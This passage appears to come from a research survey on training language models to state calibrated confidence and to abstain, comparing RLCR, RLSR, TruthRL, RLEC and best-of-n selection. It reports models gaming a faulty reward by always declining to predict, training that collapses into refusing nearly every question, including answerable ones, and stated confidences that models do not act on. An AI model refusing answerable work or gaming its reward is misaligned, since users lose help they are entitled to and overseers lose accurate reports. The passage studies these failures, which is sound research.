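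Tan and colleagues did provoke the behavior in a simple guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, and the instructions allowed it to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. With the logarithmic score it chose −1 almost every time, while with the Brier score it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. Explicitly offering the −1 option may have mattered, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model tries. A faulty reward may therefore seem safe on one set of questions and fail on another, and they do not settle exactly when this happens.

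A sound reward can also train a model badly. If all of Kalai and colleagues' targets are equally likely, the average reward satisfies every condition in Tan and colleagues' theorem, but training with it reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%. One possible reason is that its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The choice of targets also affects whether the model tends to be overconfident or underconfident. All these rewards make it best to report confidence truthfully, but some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

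### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several ways of obtaining confidence from the model trained for correctness. One was to ask for it. Another was to train a second 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier, to predict whether each answer was right. A third was to average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The last three columns average the results on six tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense that were not part of the training:

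| Confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
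| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Calibration and ranking both improved, as one would expect from a reward based on the Brier score.

On HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities of the model trained for correctness ranked answers best, although they were among the worst-calibrated scores. The model's reasoning usually settles on an answer before the model writes it, so these probabilities are close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Small differences among them still separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR's stated confidence did. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's errors that it did not express when asked. A developer with enough labeled questions could recalibrate them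 without changing their order. On the other six tests, however, the token probabilities ranked answers less well than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.68.

RLCR also asks the model to write a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states its confidence. The reward improves calibration far more than this analysis does. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas RLCR without the analysis achieved 0.09. Omitting the analysis from RLCR cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

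### Beyond the training questions

RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE was 0.21. Damani and colleagues also tested calibration by drawing several responses to each question. At most one of several different answers to a question can be right, so the confidences of the distinct answers should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so some of its stated confidences there could not have been truthful probabilities. Its totals were nearer to 1 than those of the model trained for correctness.

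Results with other models were similar but less uniform. With OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with almost no loss of accuracy. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it lowered the ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23. RLCR helped Qwen3-8B more on the other tests, raising the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.71.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, RLCR was about as accurate as correctness training (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running a second large model. RLCR ranked answers as well as the classifier when the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1.

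This extra step also gave the best calibration on unfamiliar tests, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Most of that drop came from a habit the model learned in its mathematics training, not from a conflict between calibration and accuracy. The model often found the correct answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding one line of instructions telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, while the ECE rose slightly to 0.21.

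### Training for selective prediction

RLCR optimizes calibration and correctness, and improves selection as a by-product. Two newer methods train language models for selection directly. One of them, *SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026), builds abstention into fine-tuning and optimizes the model's performance on the questions it answers. The researchers first presented this work in 2025 as *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction*. They report a better balance between coverage and performance than standard methods on general knowledge, common sense and medical concepts. They summarize these gains in terms of abstention and accuracy, not calibration.

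The other is RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), by Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They compared RLSR with RLCR on both calibration and selection, so their work tests more directly whether those two goals conflict.

RLSR aims to reduce selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, which the paper calls AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve). If a system has four answers and accepts them from most to least confident, an error in the most confident answer raises the risk at every level of coverage. That answer accounts for all of the accepted answers when the system accepts one, half when it accepts two, and so on, so the error has a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08. Errors in the second and third answers have weights of 1.08 and 0.58. An error in the least confident answer has a weight of only 0.25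 because it affects the risk only when the system accepts all four.

RLSR adds an answer's weight to the reward if the answer is correct and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. The researchers included the reward for correct answers because AURC only penalizes errors. With penalties alone, a model would reduce its expected loss on any uncertain answer by giving it the lowest possible confidence. In training, they ranked 1,536 responses together, 32 for each of 48 questions.

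The reward depends only on the order of the confidences, and it gives the model a reason to exaggerate. If a response has a weight of w and is correct with probability q, its expected reward is

wq − w(1 − q) = w(2q − 1).

When q is above one half, this increases with w. With the other responses fixed, the model therefore gains by stating more confidence, whether q is 0.55 or 0.95. When q is below one half, it gains by stating less. The gain is larger at 0.95 than at 0.55, which helps the model learn to rank answers, but nothing keeps a stated confidence of 0.95 close to the true probability.

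### What happened to calibration

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, either on HotpotQA or on mathematics problems. They tested it on similar questions and on others:

| Training and test | Measure | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, similar questions | Average selective risk | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | ECE | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, other questions | Average selective risk | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
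| | ECE | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics, similar questions | Average selective risk | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| | ECE | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics, other questions | Average selective risk | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | ECE | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

RLSR had the lowest selective risk in all four settings, and RLCR had the lowest ECE. On questions similar to HotpotQA, the most confident tenth of RLSR's answers were right 66.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for RLCR and 45.5% for correctness training. Luo and colleagues conclude that better calibration doesn't imply better selection, or vice versa.

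But each method also improved the property it didn't target. Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR reduced selective risk in every setting, and RLSR reduced ECE in every setting. A developer who starts from a model trained only for correctness can therefore expect either method to improve both properties somewhat, but the choice of method affects how much each one improves.

The stated confidences help explain the difference. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on HotpotQA questions that all three models got right and 0.39 on those that all three got wrong, while RLSR's averages were 0.89 and 0.52. RLCR had learned to state a confidence near its overall accuracy, with little variation between questions. This made it well calibrated on HotpotQA but badly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where it was right on about 90% of questions but had an ECE of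 0.40.

However, Luo and colleagues' version of RLCR was much weaker than the original. On HotpotQA questions with no missing paragraphs, even the more confident half of its answers were right only 53.6% of the time, while Damani and colleagues report 62.1% for all of the original's answers. A model with 62.1% accuracy would have an average selective risk of about 0.38 even if it ranked its answers at random, and RLSR's risk on these questions was 0.44. The original RLCR ranked its answers better than random, with an AUROC of 0.69, so it would almost certainly have done better than this RLSR. Luo and colleagues' version may have been weaker because they trained only a small set of added parameters. They used the same settings for every method, so their comparison shows how the rewards differ under those conditions, but it doesn't show that RLSR would beat a fully trained RLCR.

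The advantage also depends on how the researchers sampled and scored the answers. When responses were sampled with slight randomness and results were averaged over five runs, selective risk on HotpotQA was 0.478 for RLSR and 0.509 for RLCR, a gap less than half the size of the one in the table. The source of the confidence mattered more than the reward. When Luo and colleagues replaced stated confidence with the share of eight responses that agreed, the model trained only for correctness had a selective risk of 0.37, better than RLSR with its stated confidence. RLSR improved to 0.35 with the same method, but the method requires eight responses per question.

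### A target accuracy on medical questions

A hospital might want a model to answer only when it can be right at least 75% of the time. Luo and colleagues simulated this with questions from medical licensing exams, using the models they had trained on HotpotQA. Each model answered 57% to 59% of all questions correctly. They used 1,272 questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model, then applied it to another 1,273.

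The model trained for correctness could not reach 75% accuracy at any threshold. Even when it stated a confidence of 1, it was right only 66.6% of the time. RLCR met the target on the first set, with 81.0% of its answers correct, but fell to 72.2% on the second, where it answered 1.4% of the questions. RLSR answered 3.0% and was right on 78.9% of those in both sets. On the second set, RLCR got 13 of 18 answers right and RLSR got 30 of 38. These are too few answers to show that RLSR is more reliable, and neither model would save doctors much work.

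RLSR's threshold in this test was 1, so the model had claimed certainty for answers that were right only 78.9% of the time. The selection worked because the researchers had measured how accurate such answers were on other questions and did not rely on the stated confidence.

Luo and colleagues call this a practical tension between calibration and selection. They add that the two could agree perfectly only if every correct answer had a confidence of 1 and every wrong one a confidence of 0. That is true of perfect selection, which is impossible without knowing the outcomes. But a model that stated the true probability that each answer was correct would sacrifice neither calibration nor selection, as in the first worked example.

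A developer can also train a model for ranking first and recalibrate it afterwards. When Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the model trained for correctness, its risk-coverage curve did not change. The same kind of correction could lower RLSR's ECE without affecting selection, if the developer has a set of labeled questions similar to those the model will be asked.

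## Language models rewarded for saying they do not know

RLCR and RLSR train a model to answer every question and state its confidence, and someone else decides which answers to use. A developer can also train the model to decide for itself whether to answer, by rewarding a correct answer more than "I don't know" and "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. This reward depends only on the decision, so a model can earn it without learning how likely its answers are to be correct. Training can also make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

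### Penalizing errors but not abstentions

A model can only gain by guessing on a test that gives errors and abstentions the same score, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score them this way. They want these benchmarks to penalize errors, because adding a separate test of false statements would do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They would state the penalty in the instructions because higher penalties favor more cautious models, so no single model could do best at every penalty without being told what it is.

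Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a binary reward that gives −1 to both favors neither, while TruthRL's reward favors the abstention.

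The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, averaged over four sets of factual questions. In some tests the model also received documents retrieved for the question:

| Model | Untrained | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
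| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL cut errors by 61% to 79% compared with the untrained models, but its share of correct answers was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with the binary reward. When the Llama model was given documents, 70% of its answers were right after TruthRL, up from 41% before training.

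*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage of each abstention according to the question's difficulty. It adds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct. An abstention thus gains 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts succeed and loses 0.5 when three quarters do. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. The gain is small and comes from a single training run per method.

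### What a single threshold leaves out

With TruthRL's penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability q of being correct exceeds 0.5. TIAR's adjustment also changes sign at 0.5, so it strengthens the incentive without moving the threshold.

A model can therefore earn the highest possible reward if it knows only whether q is above or below 0.5. It should make the same decision for an answer with a 51% chance of being correct as for one with a 99% chance. If a hospital later wants answers that are at least 90% reliable, this training will not have taught the model which additional answers to withhold.

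Damani and colleagues compared this kind of training with RLCR. They gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, which again sets the threshold at 0.5. After training, they told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence:

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
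| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The abstention reward improved both ranking and calibration over correctness training, but much less than RLCR did. The test favors RLCR somewhat, because only RLCR gave the model practice in stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues also say that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, which would prevent it from learning to solve them.

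### How training can drift towards refusing everything

Heavier penalties can lead a model to refuse nearly every question, including those it would almost certainly answer correctly, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and saying "I don't know" earns 0. The model should then answer only when its chance of being correct is above 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. The training set has 80 hard questions, which the model answers correctly 25% of the time, and 20 easy ones, which it answers correctly 95% of the time. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 14.5 points in total, while answering everything loses 235.5.

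Let a be the probability that the model answers a given question, and m the average number of points it earns by answering. Its expected reward is then a × m. The model computes a by applying the sigmoid function to a score v, and raising v changes the expected reward at the rate

a(1 − a) × m.

If each question had its own adjustable score, training would lower v on the hard questions and raise it on the easy ones, and Che and colleagues prove that the model would then come close to the best policy. But a neural network computes all the scores with the same parameters, so a change that lowers the scores of the hard questions also tends to lower those of the easy ones. The hard questions dominate at the start, with 250 points at stake compared with 14.5 for the easy ones.

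As the model approaches total refusal, the factor a(1 − a) approaches zero. When a is 0.001, the push to answer an easy question is about a thousandth of 0.725. The model almost never answers, so it almost never receives the reward that would teach it to answer again.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One might expect this to pull the model back. If v₀ is the original score and β the weight of the penalty, its pull is

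β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v),

which contains the same vanishing factor. The total penalty for refusing everything is also limited. If the original model answered each question with probability 0.88, the penalty is β × log(1/0.12), or about 0.11 points per question at β = 0.05, near the top of the usual range. Refusing everything saves about 2 points per question in the example. A divergence measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as a approached zero and prevent the collapse, but it is not the one developers normally use.

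A developer who watched only the average reward could easily miss the collapse, because the reward rises steadily from about −2.4 towards 0 as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues find that the collapse needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share parameters of the kind they analyze, and abstention must be an action the model takes during training. Their remedy removes the last condition by having the model answer every question in training and report a confidence c. The system applies the threshold only once the model is in use. With the Brier score, the push on the reported confidence is 2(q − c), which has no factor that vanishes when c is low, so a report of 0 on a question with q = 0.95 still gets a strong push upward.

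The rest of their reward is for correctness, as in RLCR, but they weight correctness twice as heavily as the Brier score to create a stronger incentive to improve on questions the model can hardly answer.

### How normalization moves the threshold to one half

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also change the penalty that the developer chose. Suppose the model refuses so often that a group of G responses contains only one answer, with reward r, while the rest earn 0. The group's average is r/G and its standard deviation is |r| × √(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore

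(r − r/G) / (|r| × √(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1),

with a plus sign if the answer is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. With eight responses, the advantage is +2.65 or −2.65, whether an error costs 1 point or 9. The average push towards answering is proportional to 2q − 1, so it changes direction at q = 0.5 instead of at the intended threshold.

With a penalty of 4.5, answering a question with q = 0.7 loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should refuse it. But once answers to it are rare, normalization pushes the model to answer more. When answers are common, the full penalty applies again and pushes the model to answer less. The answer rate therefore settles at a level that depends on the group size, G, which is unrelated to how harmful an error would be.

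Che and colleagues confirmed this by training a small decision rule on top of an unchanged language model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect. Omitting the normalizing division restores the intended threshold but does not prevent the collapse.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They used an unnormalized method to rule out normalization as the cause of any collapse. The model first chose between a symbol for answering and one for refusing. About 80% of the training questions were ones it got right 15% to 35% of the time, and it got the rest right at least 90% of the time.

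The researchers tracked 500 other easy questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. But when forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run supports the proposed cause. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median answer probability on the easy ones stayed at 1.000. They also measured the gradients, which determine how strongly training changes the model. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was zero and the gradient of the pull towards the original model was below 0.000000001. In the control run, the reward's gradient was 108.

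Training a confidence report on the same mixture of questions had the opposite effect, improving both calibration and selection. Coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Some easy questions still fell below the threshold because the report underestimated the model's chance of answering them correctly.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although it had started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could have got right. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered to 1.0, though the average reached only 0.65. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can come after an extremely long delay. With a trained report, the 7B model reached a coverage of 0.98 and a Brier score of 0.05. Each 7B result comes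 from a single run.

All of these models belong to one family, and the researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test refusals in the model's own words. The confidence report came from a probe, a linear formula applied to the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that a model would learn to state such a number in words.

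### Why other abstention rewards worked

TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse. Che and colleagues point out that both set the penalty at 1, which already puts the threshold at 0.5, so normalization does not move it. They also suggest that the model may not have lost points by answering all of those training questions, especially when it had retrieved documents.

That explanation is less convincing for the tests without documents. Before TruthRL, Qwen2.5-7B gave 39 more wrong answers than correct ones per 100 questions, so answering everything would have lost points. After TruthRL, it still answered 31.5% of the questions and was right on 59% of those. Training therefore does not always lead to collapse when answering everything loses points on average. The loss here was about 0.4 points per question, compared with 2.4 in the worked example, and a smaller loss may give the model time to learn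 which questions are easy.

The condition for collapse may still be common. AA-Omniscience's scoring rule also deducts 1 point for an error, and nearly all models scored below zero on the test when it launched. Che and colleagues argue that training a model that scores below zero with this rule would initially push it towards refusal. Their argument assumes that each model refuses when its confidence falls below a sharp threshold.

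### One model for many thresholds

Kalai and colleagues wanted a model that adapts to whatever confidence target the instructions state. ERT, an earlier attempt to train such a model, produced one that refused equally often at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute the failure largely to reward normalization. Most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards. A group with one gives the model nothing to learn from, and in a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them, which was what distinguished a target of 0.9 from one of 0.1.

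Their method, RLEC, omits the division. Without it, a few questions with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty for an error, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as the target t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. By the end, a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t.

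He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 0.9 target. ERT and TruthRL hardly responded to changes in the target.

The researchers also compared RLEC with RLCR, using the confidence stated by the RLCR models to decide which answers to keep. On a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes errors at each target, RLCR did better with the 4B model (0.173 against 0.153) and RLEC did better with a 30B model (0.188 against 0.146). The RLCR models gave only round confidence values such as 0.7 or 0.8, so a user could not set the threshold as finely as with RLEC. Neither method worked well on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts. The 30B model trained with RLEC got only about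 8% of these questions right when it had to answer, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 points on average, about as much as if it had abstained at random.

RLEC might have avoided the collapse because it mixes high targets with low ones. It draws targets up to 0.9 and sets a tenth of them to zero. Answering every question breaks even at an accuracy of about 58% under its initial rewards and about 41% under its final rewards, compared with 82% under a fixed penalty of 4.5.

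Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether it is better to train the answering model or a separate selector. They trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of an abstention reward, three times each. They also kept the original model and trained a selector to predict whether each of its answers was correct. The table gives averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for an error:

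| Method | TriviaQA points | Coverage | Errors among answers | NQ-Open points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best abstention reward | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Original model's raw confidence | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Same confidence, recalibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
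| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Recalibration turned a loss on TriviaQA into a gain because the thresholds then matched the scores, although the ranking of the answers stayed the same (AUROC 0.779). The selector raised the AUROC to 0.852 and almost doubled the gain. On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, every method did worse than refusing every question. The selector still ranked answers fairly well there (AUROC 0.787), but the researchers had recalibrated its scores on TriviaQA.

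Terven et al. could not tell whether any of the four abstention rewards was better, because the differences between them varied too much from run to run. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 percentage points, even when the reward took the threshold into account. One reason may be that correct and wrong answers always differ by 1 point under this reward. If every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the group's average reward removes the threshold. He et al. saw a similar failure when they fixed b at 1, which gives the same rewards. Starting at b = 0 avoids it, because correct and wrong answers then differ by 1/(1 − t) points, or 10 points at a target t of 0.9.

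### Whether models act on the confidence they state

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether announcing the penalty for an error is enough to make a model abstain when it should, if the model already states a useful confidence. They tested ten models from 2025 on questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. They announced penalties of up to 100 points for an error and let the models abstain without penalty.

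The models almost never abstained, and neither their answers nor their stated confidence changed much as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%. With a penalty of 10 or more, it should have answered only when its confidence was above 91%, but its decisions matched its stated confidence 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

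Wang and colleagues then applied Chow's threshold to the stated confidence themselves, which improved every model's result on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. The stated confidences were far too high, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from refusing more often, so it is weak evidence of how well the confidence identified the right answers.

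Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may follow an internal confidence that differs from the number it states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this possibility. It measured Gemma 27B's confidence on a set of questions and later let the model abstain. The model abstained more often where its measured confidence had been lower, with its own cut-off at about 39%. It also abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold.

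The wording of the instructions also matters. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested prompts on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the share of questions they answered to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama-3-8B. Their own prompt includes a request for a confidence estimate, principles such as telling the truth, and a scoring rule of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It abstained on 64% of those it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right.

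Giving points for abstaining may have helped. Wang and colleagues gave none, and Zong and colleagues found that the announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect of any part of their prompt. A model that maximized its expected score would make the same decision however the points were presented, because subtracting 0.4 from all three payoffs does not change which decision is best.

For GPT-5 mini, selecting the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than letting the model decide when to answer. With the same number of answers kept, 32.3% were wrong instead of 35.5%. For the other two models, letting the model decide worked better. GPT-5 mini also answered too readily for the announced payoffs, which justify an answer only if its chance of being correct is above 70%. A model that followed them accurately would have been wrong on at most 30% of the questions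 it answered.

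## Choosing the most confident of several answers

Instead of abstaining on a hard question, a system can draw n answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest confidence, a procedure called best-of-n. Since all n answers are to the same question, a score that works well for deciding which questions to skip may be useless for choosing among the answers. Keeping the most confident answer can also make its confidence too high, even if the scores were calibrated before selection, whereas accepting every answer above a fixed threshold does not.

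### Ranking answers to the same question

Suppose a model gives eight answers to each question, and each answer has a 90% chance of being correct on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. A score that assigns every answer its question's success rate, 0.9 or 0.3, is perfectly calibrated. But all eight answers to a question then have the same confidence, so choosing the highest amounts to picking one at random.

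A second score gives 0.3 to correct answers and 0.2 to wrong ones on the easy questions, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the hard ones. It is badly miscalibrated, and it ranks wrong answers to hard questions above correct answers to easy ones. But within each question, the correct answers always come first, so the highest of eight is correct whenever any of them is:

| Score | Calibrated | AUROC over all answers | Accuracy, best of 8 |
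|---|---|---|---|
| The question's success rate | Yes | 0.81 | 60% |
| The second score | No | 0.34 | 97% |

AUROC is as misleading as calibration for choosing among answers to one question, because most of the pairs it compares are answers to different questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes telling questions apart from telling apart answers to the same question. Best-of-n requires telling apart answers to the same question, but training for calibration encourages models to tell questions apart.

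### The best-calibrated score chose worst

Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested a version that weights each vote by confidence. A response with confidence c gets a weight proportional to exp(c/T), and the answer with the largest total weight wins.

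The temperature T controls how much confidence affects the vote. Suppose one response gives answer A with a confidence of 0.9, and two give answer B with 0.6 and 0.5. At T = 1, the weights are 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B, so B wins. At T = 0.2, the weights are 90 and 32, so A wins. A very high T gives an ordinary majority vote, and a T close to zero selects the most confident response. The researchers tuned T to make the vote more accurate, not to make the confidence match the share of correct answers.

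They used nine open models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics collections (GSM8K and MATH), a test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and a set of varied reasoning tasks (Big-Bench-Hard). They drew 30 responses to each question and compared four kinds of confidence:

- the average probability of the response's tokens (response probability)
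- a stated rating of 0 or 1
- a stated rating from 0 to 100
- P(True), the probability the model gives to the token "1" when it rates its response 0 or 1

To measure what the vote needs, they defined within-question discrimination. It takes every pair of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, and gives the share in which the correct response has the higher confidence. (The printed formula gives no credit for ties, but the result for the 0-or-1 rating suggests that they counted as one half, which would make 50% chance level.)

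In the table, "responses saved" is how many fewer responses the weighted vote needed than a majority vote of equal accuracy:

| Confidence | Responses saved | Within-question discrimination | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

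The best-calibrated score, the 0-or-1 rating, was the least useful for choosing. Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings, although with only four methods this would happen by chance one time in 24. The Brier score didn't predict the order, because it also rewards telling easy questions from hard ones.

These results show that a developer can't pick a score for best-of-n by its calibration. They don't show that calibration harms the choice, because P(True), the best method for choosing, had the second-lowest ECE. The researchers calculated ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling, so the differences in calibration remained after a standard correction.

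Weighting the vote by confidence mainly reduced the number of responses needed. With P(True), a weighted vote of 10 responses was as accurate as a majority vote of 18.6 responses. When both votes used 10 responses, the weighted vote was only 1.1% more accurate in relative terms. P(True) gave similar values to most responses, and without a tuned T in the weighting, the saving in responses fell from 46% to 32%.

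The differences in confidence reflected the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students examined 90 responses without seeing the confidence or the correct answers. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as missing calculations, in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence.

P(True) doesn't work in every setting. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.47 for it, slightly worse than chance, and warns against assuming that confidence is reliable in small models trained with reinforcement learning and sampled with high randomness.

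### Highest confidence or most votes

If answers can be compared, a majority vote usually beats the single most confident response. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed a confidence score that can be computed without further prompts to the model. Self-certainty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from uniform, then averages the result over the response, so the score is not a probability.

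The researchers also tried a vote weighted by rank. The most confident of N responses casts N^p votes, the next casts (N − 1)^p, and the last casts one. With p = 0 this is a majority vote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH in percent:

| Rule | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| First response with an answer | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 |
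| Vote weighted by rank, p = 1.2 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Choosing by self-certainty alone was better than taking the first answer, but worse than majority voting. Weighting the votes by self-certainty raised the average accuracy over four sets of questions slightly, from 56.2% to 56.5%. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing programs, where hardly any two responses are the same and a vote is impossible. On such tasks, choosing by self-certainty beat the usual method of always taking the most likely next token, and it improved with more samples.

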